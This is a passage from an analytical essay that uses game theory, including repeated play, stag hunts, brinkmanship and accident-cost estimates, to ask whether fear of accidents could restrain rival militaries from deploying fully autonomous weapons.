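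Autonomous weapons resemble this amended version more than the original, because one side's success on the battlefield does not stop the other side's weapons from malfunctioning. A military using the model should therefore expect a stag hunt in only a narrow range of cases, or in none.

### Repeated play

The analysis so far assumes that each side chooses once. Rival militaries choose again whenever they buy weapons or rewrite their orders. Restraint may then survive even when c_T is below g, because a side that deploys will face its rival's response.

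Suppose each keeps human control as long as the other always has, and deploys permanently after the first violation. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. A side that breaks the arrangement gains g − c_T for one period. In every later period it gets P − c_P instead of R, a loss of R − P + c_P. How much those later losses weigh depends on the *discount factor* δ (delta), the value today of one unit received next period. A loss repeated in every future period is worth δ/(1 − δ) times a single one. Restraint pays if the future loss is at least as large as the immediate gain, which requires

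δ ≥ (g − c_T) / (g − c_T + R − P + c_P).

With the base payoffs and no accidents, δ must be at least 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. With an accident cost of 2, the minimum falls to 3/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. A cost that arises only when both sides deploy cannot make restraint stable in a single choice, but it can help when the choice is repeated, because it makes the punishment worse.

Accidents caused by a side's own weapons help more, because they reduce the gain from breaking the arrangement and also continue during the punishment. If each deployer loses 1 to its own weapons, so that c_T and c_P are both 1, the requirement is 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. A solo accident cost of 1 therefore lowers the requirement as much as a clash cost of 2. If c_T and c_P are both 2, the requirement falls to 0.25.

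A period is best understood as the time a rival needs to notice a deployment and respond. If a government discounts the future at 10 per cent a year (dividing by 1.1 for each year of delay), a discount factor of 0.75 corresponds to a period of about three years and one of 0.5 to about seven. With clashes costing 2, the arrangement could therefore survive even if a violation went unanswered for more than twice as long.

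The risk of war lowers the discount factor. Suppose a rival would respond within a year, but there is a 20 per cent chance each year of a war that ends the rivalry. The discount factor is then 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73, which is slightly too low for restraint without accidents but comfortably high enough if clashes cost 2. A government that expects war within months has little reason to hold back for the sake of later rounds. If both sides knew which round would be the last, neither would hold back in that round, so neither would have a reason to do so in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

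Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a repeated game. In each round the new technology may arrive and end the game, and until it does the countries earn smaller returns from gradual progress. They find that restraint can last under grim trigger if the technology is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if two restrained countries earn more in the meantime than two accelerating ones.

Repeated play does not help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition made the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation began to appear only when the model included risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control. Grim trigger works because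 the victim of a violation survives to punish it, but if a weapon settled the contest at once, the victim might be unable to do so.

The victim must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Abraham and colleagues note that their calculation assumes a country would rather accelerate than hold back once its rival had accelerated for good. For weapons, this requires c_P − c_S to be below m. With the base payoffs, where c_S is zero and clashes cost 2, a side punishing a violation gets −3 by deploying and would get −4 by holding back, so the threat is credible. If clashes cost 5, deploying brings −6, so the victim would rather hold back, and a rival that knows this has little to fear from breaking the arrangement.

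In that case, another possible punishment is for the victim to deploy while the violator returns to human control. The violator then gets −4 in every later period and the victim gets 3. Neither side wants to change this pattern once it is in place, but the violator must first accept that it is the one to give way. No punishment can be harsher, because a side can always secure −4 by keeping human control. The lowest discount factor that can sustain restraint is therefore 3/(3 + 4), or about 0.43. The threshold under grim trigger approaches the same figure as c_P approaches 3, and raising the cost of clashes from 3 to 300 would not lower this minimum further.

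## Whether real accident costs reach the threshold

Mutual human control is stable when c_T, the accident cost of deploying alone, exceeds the temptation g. To put a figure on c_T, suppose a state's autonomous weapons have n encounters a year with something they could attack by mistake, such as a rival's patrol or a friendly aircraft. Each encounter has a probability p of ending in an unintended engagement. That engagement causes a direct loss D and, with probability e, leads to a wider conflict that costs the state a further L. The expected cost per year is

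n × p × (D + e × L).

The same sum for weapons under human control gives a second figure, and c_T is the difference between the two.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. A state has 100 encounters a year and p is 0.002, so it has one unintended engagement every five years on average. D is $0.1 billion, roughly the price of a modern fighter aircraft, L is $5,000 billion and g is $2 billion a year. If accidents under human control are negligible, the expected cost equals g when

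0.2 × (0.1 + 5,000e) = 2,

which gives e = 0.00198, or about 1 in 500. At that point the yearly chance of an accidental war is about 1 in 2,500. Direct losses contribute only $20 million a year to the cost, and the risk of war contributes the other $1.98 billion.

Human error raises the break-even value of e. If people made half as many unintended attacks as the machines, and their attacks were just as likely to escalate, human control would avoid only half the accident cost, and e would have to be about 1 in 250.

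The next table shows the break-even value of e for other values of p and g.

| | g = $0.2 billion | g = $2 billion | g = $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p = 0.0002** | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |
| **p = 0.002** | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| **p = 0.02** | Zero: direct losses alone equal g | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 500 |

A tenfold error in p or g changes the answer about tenfold, and errors that large are easy to make in either. The temptation is the gain from full autonomy over the best weapon that a person still controls, and that weapon may be very good. Scharre suggests that a person in a nearby vehicle could approve attacks over a short-range link that resists jamming. If that works, full autonomy adds little, and even rare accidents could outweigh the gain.

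### What a clean record can show

Suppose a weapon has had 1,000 encounters without a mistake. If p were 0.3 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An analyst can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 0.3 per cent, but not that it is any lower. If p were 0.2 per cent, as in the example, a weapon would get through 1,000 encounters without a mistake about one time in seven. Showing with the same confidence that p is below 0.02 per cent, the lowest value in the table, would take some 15,000 encounters without a mistake, or 150 years at 100 a year. Any software update might change p, and the earlier encounters would then be a poor guide to its new value.

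States have much less experience of escalation. To show with the same confidence that e is below 1 in 500, a state would need a record of about 1,500 unintended engagements, none of which led to a wider conflict. At one engagement every five years, that record would take 7,500 years to accumulate.

A government could also make a very bad decision and see no sign of it for decades. At the break-even point, the chance of fifty years without an accidental war would be about 98 per cent. If e were ten times higher, deployment would on average do about ten times as much harm as good, but that chance would still be about 82 per cent.

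Without enough data, people have to rely on judgement, and their estimates can differ enormously. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that NASA staff put the chance of losing a space shuttle at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. The engineers were probably closer, since NASA lost a second shuttle less than 100 missions after the first. A similar disagreement about p would change the expected cost by a factor of 1,000.

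Even a very low p leads to accidents when n is large, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. At the 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide that Scharre uses in an example, two million encounters would lead to about 200 attacks on friendly forces.

### Secret and disputed incidents

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) looks at self-driving cars because American companies must report their crashes, while militaries do not readily share problems with AI on the battlefield. In half of the crashes in California in 2023, the self-driving car had apparently braked for an obstacle that did not exist, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another third followed unexpected actions by other people. The designers had anticipated neither type, only the missed obstacles and planning errors that made up the remaining 17 per cent. A forecast limited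 to the anticipated types would have predicted only about a sixth of the crashes.

Even a well-publicised accident can be hard to classify. In March 2026, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets, according to the US Central Command (CENTCOM) statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reported a general consensus that a Patriot missile was to blame, but also cited a Wall Street Journal report in which anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that in June, Iranian pilots said on state television that a Kuwaiti jet had fired in the confusion they caused. The loss could raise the estimate of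 c_T if a Patriot fired in automatic mode, because it would then count as an accident with an autonomous weapon, but it could lower the estimate if a pilot fired, because an analyst must subtract human error.

Ukrainian investigators could read the object-recognition code of the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia because the code was unencrypted, according to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. If it had been encrypted, they might not have known what the drone was looking for. As in this case, the evidence may come from an enemy with its own reasons to publish it.

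### Published estimates of accidental war

None of the published estimates considered here covers wars that autonomous weapons might start by accident. The closest substitutes are estimates of nuclear war. According to a 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, the measurements needed to model a related danger, crises in which states delegate strategic decisions to AI, "cannot simply be looked up".

The most detailed estimate comes from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that could cause an unwanted event, to estimate how likely the United States or Russia is to launch nuclear missiles in response to a false warning. Their median estimate was 0.9 per cent a year and their mean 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent, a factor of 350.

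The false alarm rate is based on real data. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD, which runs the American warning system, had between 43 and 255 minor alerts a year. It had two serious alerts in some years and none in the others. NORAD stopped releasing the figures in the mid-1980s.

There are almost no data on the last step, a leader's decision to launch, because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues first treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the cases in which nobody launched. After k such cases, the average probability is 1/(k + 2). They knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered launching, after Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, and one case gives an average of 1 in 3. Applied to accidental drone clashes, the method would put e at 1 in 12 after ten harmless clashes and would reach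 1 in 500 only after 498, so the result would depend far more on the starting assumption than on experience.

History does little to narrow the range. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly risk above about 8 per cent. They also quote Martin Hellman's earlier estimate of about 1 per cent a year for nuclear war from all causes. The similarity between his estimate and theirs is weaker support than it seems, because they took their frequency of crises from him.

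*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists other estimates, made by forecasting groups in autumn 2022, when Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons. In October, Samotsvety gave a 16 per cent chance that Russia would detonate one in Ukraine within 12 months. Six weeks later, Good Judgment said 5 per cent. Samotsvety also gave a 1.6 per cent chance of nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine, which implies that about one detonation in ten would lead to a wider nuclear war. The forecasters follow such questions closely, but their estimates are judgements, because they had no comparable cases to count.

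Some researchers set out the routes to war without relying on a single overall figure. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) offers a framework for calculating that probability. A RAND report contains fault trees for three routes to a nuclear conflict between the United States and Russia. The route closest to a drone accident is the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia.

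The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study required by the US Congress, concludes that there is little direct evidence for such probabilities and that analysts often have only expert judgement. It finds that comparing the risks of different options is useful, but that the policy relevance of an overall risk figure is unclear.

In the first example, autonomous weapons reach the threshold if they add 0.04 percentage points to the yearly chance of war, which is less than a twentieth of Barrett and colleagues' median estimate. If a government believed it already faced a risk close to that median, expecting a slight increase would be enough to make deploying alone a bad choice.

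### Peacetime, crisis and war

The break-even chance of a wider war is the added chance, over the whole period, at which deploying alone no longer leaves a state better off. It equals the gain left after direct accident losses, divided by L, and it depends heavily on when the state deploys. The last column of the next table gives this chance, and the figures are again illustrative.

| Setting | g | Direct accident losses | Further loss L | Break-even chance of a wider war |
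|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime patrols, one year | $0.5 billion | $0.02 billion | $5,000 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Crisis between nuclear powers, one month | $20 billion | $0.1 billion | $50,000 billion | 1 in 2,500 |
| War already under way, one year | $20 billion | $2 billion | $500 billion | 1 in 28 |

On a peacetime patrol, permission to fire without approval is worth little, because there is seldom anything to shoot at and usually time to ask. A small risk of war can therefore outweigh it. But leaders also have time to investigate an accident. In March 2022, the National Academies recount, a malfunction during maintenance sent an Indian missile into Pakistan. The two countries have fought four wars and both have nuclear weapons, but they did not fight over this. So the threshold is low in peacetime, but the risk may be low too. A government might also deploy in peacetime to be ready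 for war, and then g should include part of the wartime gain.

The threshold is easiest to reach in a crisis between nuclear powers. On Barrett and colleagues' assumptions, the United States and Russia spend less than 0.2 per cent of the time in crisis, but crises account for about half the risk, so a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. Their averages also imply roughly one mistaken launch for every three crises. That rate is hard to believe, and they warn that some of their inputs are probably too high. But even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, about 1 in 300 per crisis, autonomous weapons would have to raise that risk by only an eighth to reach the break-even point in the table.

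A drone could help to cause a nuclear alarm by mistaking an early-warning radar for an ordinary air-defence radar and attacking it. According to accounts that Barrett and colleagues cite, NORAD would have treated the loss of a warning sensor to presumed hostile action during a crisis as a sign of missile attack. A drone could also do great harm when it identifies its target correctly. China has missiles and command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and the National Academies warn that China might interpret an American attack on them as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

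In a war already under way, a mistaken attack on enemy troops is one among thousands, so it adds little risk of escalation, while the gain from better weapons is large. Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that machines hold more and more of the front line in Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia. *What happens when war gets automated?*, by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a drone at around $1,000. People still pilot most of these drones, so this is evidence for the value of drones in general, while g is only the extra value that autonomy adds. That extra value is greatest where jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

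Scharre thinks a state fighting for its existence may logically accept bigger risks with its weapons. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting entirely.

The two armies' behavior so far fits a c_T below g. After the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, both kept testing drones that choose their own targets. But this is weak evidence about the true cost, because it shows only what commanders expect and which losses they count. People still chose most targets in the autumn of 2026, though that may reflect immature software as much as fear of accidents.

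Such a war could also escalate, for example if a drone attacked a neighbouring NATO country by mistake. If the further loss were $5,000 billion instead of $500 billion, the break-even chance would fall from 1 in 28 to about 1 in 280.

### Whose losses count

D and L should include only the losses that the deploying government counts. In the first example, ignoring direct losses to foreigners would hardly change the result, because direct losses make up only 1 per cent of the cost at the break-even point. Ignoring the rival's share of war damage would matter more. If $5,000 billion were the total for both sides and the government counted only its own half, the break-even value of e would double to about 1 in 250.

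A country that shoots down an ally's aircraft in wartime may face only a small penalty. After Kuwait shot down the three F-15Es, CENTCOM said publicly that it was "grateful for the efforts of the Kuwaiti defense forces". The United States needed Kuwait's help in the war and may have complained in private. But an ally that expects public thanks after such an accident has less reason to be careful than one that expects a penalty.

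Governments may give civilians on the other side even less weight. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, asks how a country at war should balance survival, autonomy and ethics. Ukraine has both moral and practical reasons to count civilian deaths as a cost, because it depends on foreign support that it could lose if its weapons killed many civilians.

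Fear of retaliation can be enough to make even an indifferent government careful in peacetime or a crisis, but there is little further retaliation to fear when the enemy is already attacking as hard as it can.

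## Why a large enough cost may still fail to restrain either side

Even if the cost of deploying alone exceeds the temptation, so that mutual human control is stable, both rivals may still deploy. In a stag hunt, mutual deployment is also stable, and a side that doubts its rival's restraint may deploy because it seems safer. A side that expects its rival to deploy has even less reason to wait. Some governments may also find the danger of accidents useful.

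### How much confidence restraint requires

Take the case in which any deployment, by either side or both, costs each side c. With the base payoffs, the temptation g and the matching gain m are both 3, and the game becomes a stag hunt once c exceeds 3. Let p be the probability that the rival keeps human control. If it does, a side gains c − g by holding back instead of deploying. If it doesn't, the side loses m by holding back. Restraint is therefore better on average when p(c − g) is greater than (1 − p)m, which gives

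p > m/(m + c − g).

Since g and m are both 3 here, the right-hand side is simply 3/c.

| Shared cost c | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | 97% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 12 | 25% |
| 30 | 10% |

When the accident cost is just above the threshold, mutual restraint is stable, but a side is hardly ever wise to choose it. Higher costs greatly reduce how confident a side must be that its rival will also hold back, but never to zero. Even at a cost of 30, a side that is 95 per cent sure its rival will deploy does better by deploying too.

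Restraint is *risk-dominant* if it is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival equally likely to do either thing. With accident costs that differ between outcomes, a side gains c_T − g by holding back against a restrained rival and loses m − (c_P − c_S) by holding back against one that has deployed. At even odds the gain must exceed the loss, so the condition is

c_T + c_P − c_S > g + m.

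In the shared case this means a cost above 6, twice what stability requires.

Clashes between the two fleets matter here because c_P appears in this condition. Suppose g is 3, m is 5 and each deployer loses 3.5 to its own weapons. If the two fleets' accidents simply add up, a side needs to be 75 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If each side loses another 1.4 to clashes, it needs to be only 17 per cent confident, because deploying against a deployed rival is then barely better than holding back. Clashes cannot make restraint stable by themselves, but they can make it much less risky once a deployer's other losses have made it stable.

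### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Experimenters have often had people play stag hunts for small sums of money. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants and then ran their own. In the earlier experiments, cooperation was more common when it required less confidence in the other player. But among games in which cooperation was not risk-dominant, some groups had stopped cooperating altogether by the eighth round and others cooperated without exception.

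In the main part of the new experiment, 70 students at Brown University played 16 different stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. The next table shows six of the games. The second column gives the shared accident cost that would require the same confidence in the example above as the game does.

| Confidence needed to cooperate | Equivalent shared cost c | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 15 |
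|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.75 | 60% | 50% |
| 67% | 4.5 | 44% | 10% |
| 53% | 5.7 | 43% | 19% |
| 47% | 6.4 | 59% | 40% |
| 38% | 7.9 | 73% | 91% |
| 24% | 12.75 | 84% | 97% |

As players gained experience, they moved further in the direction they already leaned. Cooperation collapsed in the games where a player needed to be about two-thirds confident that the other would cooperate, and became nearly universal where a quarter was enough. Risk dominance predicted behaviour poorly when the required confidence was near 50 per cent. In the game that required 47 per cent, cooperation was risk-dominant, but most players had abandoned it by the end, while half were still cooperating in the game that required 80 per cent.

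Outcomes depended on history as well as payoffs. In a game that required 43 per cent confidence, one group ended with more than 90 per cent of its members cooperating and another with fewer than 20 per cent. An analyst who knew the exact payoffs could not have predicted which group would cooperate.

Cooperation was higher when Dal Bó and colleagues gave other students a single game to play. In one game that required 62 per cent confidence, cooperation rose to a high level as these students gained experience, but it fell to 20 per cent among the students who played 16 games at once. A single game with five options produced much the same behaviour as one with two, which counts against the researchers' suspicion that the larger task's complexity explained the difference. Players' attitudes to risk also had little effect.

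Students playing strangers for about $35 are a rough guide to how governments would behave. Rival governments can talk and can remember each other's past actions, which should help them cooperate. But the students knew the payoffs, while military planners can only guess at the cost of an accident.

### How small doubts spread

Uncertainty about the cost can remove one of the two stable outcomes. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes an earlier model by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in which each player observes the payoffs with a small error. For example, suppose again that g is 3 and m is 5. Each deployer bears the cost of its own accidents, clashes add no further cost, and each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the accident cost.

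A side that estimates the accident cost at below 3 deploys whatever its rival does. A side whose estimate is 3.1 would hold back only if it were 95 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too. It cannot be that sure, because the rival's estimate may well be below 3, so it deploys. A side whose estimate is 3.2 can work this out and deploys for the same reason, and the argument repeats for higher estimates up to 4.

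The same reasoning also works downwards from high estimates. A side whose estimate is above 5 holds back whatever its rival does, which reassures a side at 4.9 enough to hold back too, then one at 4.8, and so on down to 4. A side at exactly 4 thinks its rival is as likely to deploy as not, and it needs exactly 50 per cent confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back itself. Both sides therefore deploy when the cost is clearly below 4 and hold back when it is clearly above. Between 3 and 4, they deploy even though mutual restraint would be better for both, and would be stable if each knew the exact cost and knew that the other knew it.

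With a shared cost, the upward reasoning runs from a cost of 3 to a cost of 6. No similar reasoning works downward from high costs, because no shared cost is high enough to make a side hold back when it is sure its rival will deploy. So restraint is possible above 6 but not assured.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, neither government can observe the other's reasons for arming, such as prestige or pressure from a constituency. A very small proportion of governments would arm whatever their rival did, and the rest would prefer that nobody armed.

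Suppose 1 per cent of possible governments would always deploy, and another 2 per cent would deploy if they saw at least a 1 per cent chance that the rival would. The total is then 3 per cent. If a further 4 per cent would deploy at a 3 per cent chance, the total rises to 7 per cent. If the pattern continues, it rises to 15, 31 and 63 per cent, and then to 100. Two peaceful governments will then both deploy, because each fears that the other will deploy out of fear.

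This does not happen in every population. If each new group of deployers raised the perceived danger enough to bring in only half as many more, the total would go from 1 per cent to 1.5, then 1.75, and eventually settle at 2 per cent. The outcome depends on how many governments are close to deploying, which may matter more than how many are truly aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this kind of distrust may have driven the arms race before the First World War and the one between India and Pakistan.

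### Whether talking helps

The two governments may not be able to secure restraint by telling each other that they want it. The economist Robert Aumann doubted that such talk would work in a stag hunt, because each side wants the other to hold back whether or not it plans to do so itself. An aggressive government would therefore make the same promise as a peaceful one.

Baliga and Sjöström got around this objection by considering three types of government. A very tough one arms whatever its rival does, a normal one arms only if it is nearly certain that its rival will, and a fairly tough one wants to match its rival. The very tough and normal governments both send a friendly message, since both mainly want the rival to stay unarmed. The fairly tough one does best by sending a hostile message. This makes its rival more likely to arm but leaves no doubt about what the rival will do, and a fairly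 tough government most wants to avoid guessing wrong.

A friendly message then carries some information, because the fairly tough governments do not send one. If the very tough ones are rare enough, two normal governments that exchange friendly messages can safely hold back, and the probability of an arms race can fall from certainty to nearly zero.

Attempts to limit arms races have a mixed record. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany responded with hostility and the battleship race continued. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, but did not intend to keep the agreement. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1963 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union restricting nuclear tests as a case where both sides may have been sincere.

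Talking can only ease doubts about motives. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint is worthless because each side gains by breaking it. Talking also can't repair a faulty warning system. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, modelled two players who each fear that a false alarm will lead the other to attack. Rivals with autonomous weapons could trust each other's intentions completely and still have this fear.

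### When the rival seems certain to deploy

Instead of trusting its rival, a side may assume that the rival is certain to deploy. In Tan's race to deploy first, the loss from a shared catastrophe then doesn't affect its decision. In the earlier example, the technology was worth V = 20 to the leader, worked safely with probability π = 0.8 and cost I = 10. Leading was therefore better than following by 6, however large the shared loss D.

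In Abraham and colleagues' RAND model, a shared cost does matter if the rival holds back. Most governments would be less certain than either model supposes. Let q be the probability that nobody deploys if this side waits. Waiting then exposes it to the catastrophe only with probability 1 − q, and leading is better than waiting by

πV − I − q(1 − π)D.

At D = 100, the net gain from moving first is 6 − 20q, where q is a side's confidence that its rival will wait, so waiting is better if q is above 30 per cent. At D = 1,000, waiting is better if q is above 3 per cent. Tan's result is the case where q is zero, and the RAND result is the case where q is one. Between these cases, the confidence needed to make waiting better is the gain from moving first divided by the expected shared loss, the same calculation that gave 3/c. A greater catastrophe therefore restrains a side that has any real hope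 of its rival's restraint, but has no effect on a side without that hope.

Tan makes a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence. If each side can retaliate after a first strike, a government that waits can expect to survive, because its rival also has good reason to wait. The government therefore weighs the full loss from a failed first strike, and a higher D makes striking less attractive.

Tan's race model fits autonomous weapons imperfectly because it assumes the leader takes all or nearly all of the value. A state whose rival deploys autonomous drones can usually build its own a year later. If the follower in the example kept a quarter of the value, leading would be worth 2 less than following, and neither side would hurry. The model fits better in a crisis, when a few weeks' advantage might decide the war.

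A side that thinks its own systems are safer than its rival's has an extra motive to lead, and that motive can be enough by itself. In the example, a side that put safety at 80 per cent for both would lead only if V were at least 12.5. If it instead put its rival's figure at 70 per cent and D were 100, it would lead even if V were zero, solely to keep the rival from going first. Both governments can reason this way at once, although at most one can be right about whose technology is safer.

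Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race, and might speed it up if each side took it as further proof that the other was careless. For autonomous weapons, the effect depends on whose weapons caused the disaster. A military that sees its rival's drones attack a village may well become more confident in its own drones, but one that has shot down its own pilots learns about c_T, the cost of deploying alone, which does not cancel.

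### Danger as a bargaining tool

The argument so far has assumed that both governments want fewer accidents. Schelling pointed out that a state in a crisis may want some risk of disaster. A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be close to suicide. But a government can credibly take steps that might lead to war by accident, and then wait for its rival to give way. Schelling called this the "threat that leaves something to chance".

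Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 to the first and 5 to the second, and a war would cost each of them 100. The first would accept a risk of war of up to 9.1 per cent to win the dispute (10/110), while the second would accept only 4.8 per cent (5/105). If the first raises the risk to just above 4.8 per cent and the second knows the first will persist, the second should give way.

If the cost of war doubles to 200, the limits fall to 4.8 and 2.4 per cent. The first state still wins, and needs only half as much risk to do so. The expected loss hardly changes, because the risk halves while the loss doubles. A worse catastrophe makes each crisis less likely to end in war, but it does not stop governments from using the risk of war to pressure each other.

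Autonomous weapons could supply risk of this kind. In the RAND wargame, players switched their systems to different autonomous settings to show resolve. When a government does this, some of the accident risk counts toward what it gains by deploying, so g is larger than the weapons' military value alone.

Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, applies Schelling's idea to AI and nuclear weapons. He thinks the risks of an automatic response outweigh any likely advantage in bargaining, although on one view it makes a threat more credible, because no frightened leader can call it off and the enemy has less reason to test it. Leaders will probably underestimate the chance of an accident, because they tend to overestimate their control over events and to see their opponents as more coordinated than they are. But Johnson also notes that when the danger comes from outside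 forces, a crisis is less a test of will, and a leader may find it less humiliating to step back. He acknowledges that his arguments are mostly deductive, because there is little evidence on how leaders behave near nuclear war.

Drones may also be unable to show resolve. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that between roughly equal states, a credible signal still requires putting people at risk, so the new weapons will change crises relatively little. A strong state facing a weak one may gain more, because it can make credible threats without putting its soldiers at risk. This argument is persuasive if the drones endanger only themselves, but sending them does put people at risk if a stray attack could start a war.

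### Who takes the risk

In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Kenkel and Schram (2024) ask which governments accept more danger. Their results hold for every bargaining procedure of a certain class, not just one. In what they call a contest of nerves, governments differ only in how badly they would fare in a war. The one that would fare better runs at least as much risk of accidental war, and gets at least as good a settlement, provided nobody would start a war deliberately.

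In their example, a state can choose a cautious policy, with a 5 per cent risk of war and 40 per cent of the disputed prize, or a bold one, with a 20 per cent risk and 75 per cent of the prize. If the whole prize is worth 1 and war would cost the state 2, the cautious policy is worth 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.28 and the bold one 0.20, so the state chooses the cautious policy. If war would cost it only 1, the values are 0.33 and 0.40, so it chooses the bold one. The cautious policy becomes the better choice once the cost of war exceeds about 1.47. A large enough cost would therefore make every state in this example choose the cautious policy, but that policy still carries a 5 per cent risk of war.

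The pattern can reverse when the risky policy is also useful in itself and its cost differs between states. Kenkel and Schram call this a contest of capabilities. Their second example keeps the same risks and shares but lowers the cost of war to 0.3 for a weaker state and 0.1 for a stronger one. The cautious policy costs the stronger state 0.1 and the bold one costs it 0.4, while the weaker state's costs are 0.45 and 0.5. The stronger state does better with caution (0.275 against 0.18), but the weaker one does better with boldness (0.04 against −0.085) because caution would save it only 0.05.

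Their main example is Western support for Ukraine. Western governments send arms to help Ukraine fight, and accept some risk of a wider war as a side effect. Autonomous weapons may spread for a similar reason. An army with plenty of soldiers and good remotely controlled weapons has a safe alternative that puts it at little disadvantage, but an army short of infantry and facing heavy jamming may not. The second army might deploy autonomous weapons first even though it has more to fear from a wider war.

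### The reward for deploying first

Brinkmanship is most tempting when clashes between opposing weapons are very costly but a side can deploy alone without much harm to itself. This is the game of chicken. In the earlier example, where clashes cost each side 5, if one government deploys first and convinces its rival that it will not turn back, the rival gets −4 by holding back and −6 by deploying. The rival should therefore hold back, which gives the first government 3.

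If clashes cost only 1, deploying first would fail, because the rival would get −2 by matching it and −4 by holding back. Deploying first works only if the damage from clashes exceeds what the rival would otherwise gain by matching. The cost that people might hope would deter deployment is then the reason a rival would submit to it. If both governments follow this reasoning and deploy at the same time, both end at −6.

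Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, similarly find that a higher cost of war can make war more likely, because each side expects the other to give way. In their model of disputed territory, each side can order its forces to seize more land, and cannot take the order back. If only one side gives the order, the other may concede or fight. If both do, there is a war.

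In a simplified version, two states each hold half of a territory worth 10, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. If war costs each side 1, fighting is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so a state that has lost land will concede as long as it keeps at least 4, and its rival can seize land worth 1. If war costs 4, fighting is worth only 1, and the rival can seize land worth 4. A costlier war makes seizure more profitable until the cost reaches 5, when the rival can take all of the other state's land. Above 5, a higher cost only makes a simultaneous seizure worse, which should discourage both states from seizing land.

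Baliga and Sjöström think this logic may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. Asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, he said no, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier." China and India both moved troops into contested mountains from 1958. Neither could easily withdraw, and they went to war in 1962 although neither had wanted to.

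The model assumes that a side that doesn't challenge the other can always avoid war by conceding. If an attack could come without warning, high costs and a large first-strike advantage could instead produce a game driven by fear, like the stag hunt. Autonomous weapons are also poorly suited to making commitments, because software determines whether a drone waits for approval, so a rival can't easily verify a threat to deploy or a promise to hold back.

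### Shorter wars and larger forces

A government that fears accidents might try to win faster. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) models two nuclear-armed states in dispute over something important but not vital. The defender chooses how strong a conventional force to maintain, and the challenger decides whether to challenge. If it does, the defender gives way or fights. While they fight, an accident may set off a nuclear war at any moment. Evenly matched forces fight longer, so the total risk of nuclear war is highest when they meet.

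If p is the defender's chance of winning and α sets the pace of the fighting, the war ends conventionally at a rate of α/[p(1 − p)]. It ends by nuclear accident at a rate of n, so the chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is n divided by the sum of the two rates. With α = 1 and n = 0.01, this chance is about 0.25 per cent when p is 50 per cent and 0.09 per cent when p is 90 per cent.

A state can therefore reduce the danger by bringing overwhelming force. If autonomous weapons doubled n but raised p from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of a nuclear exchange would fall from 0.25 to 0.18 per cent. A state that fears a long, accident-prone war could then have a reason to deploy them.

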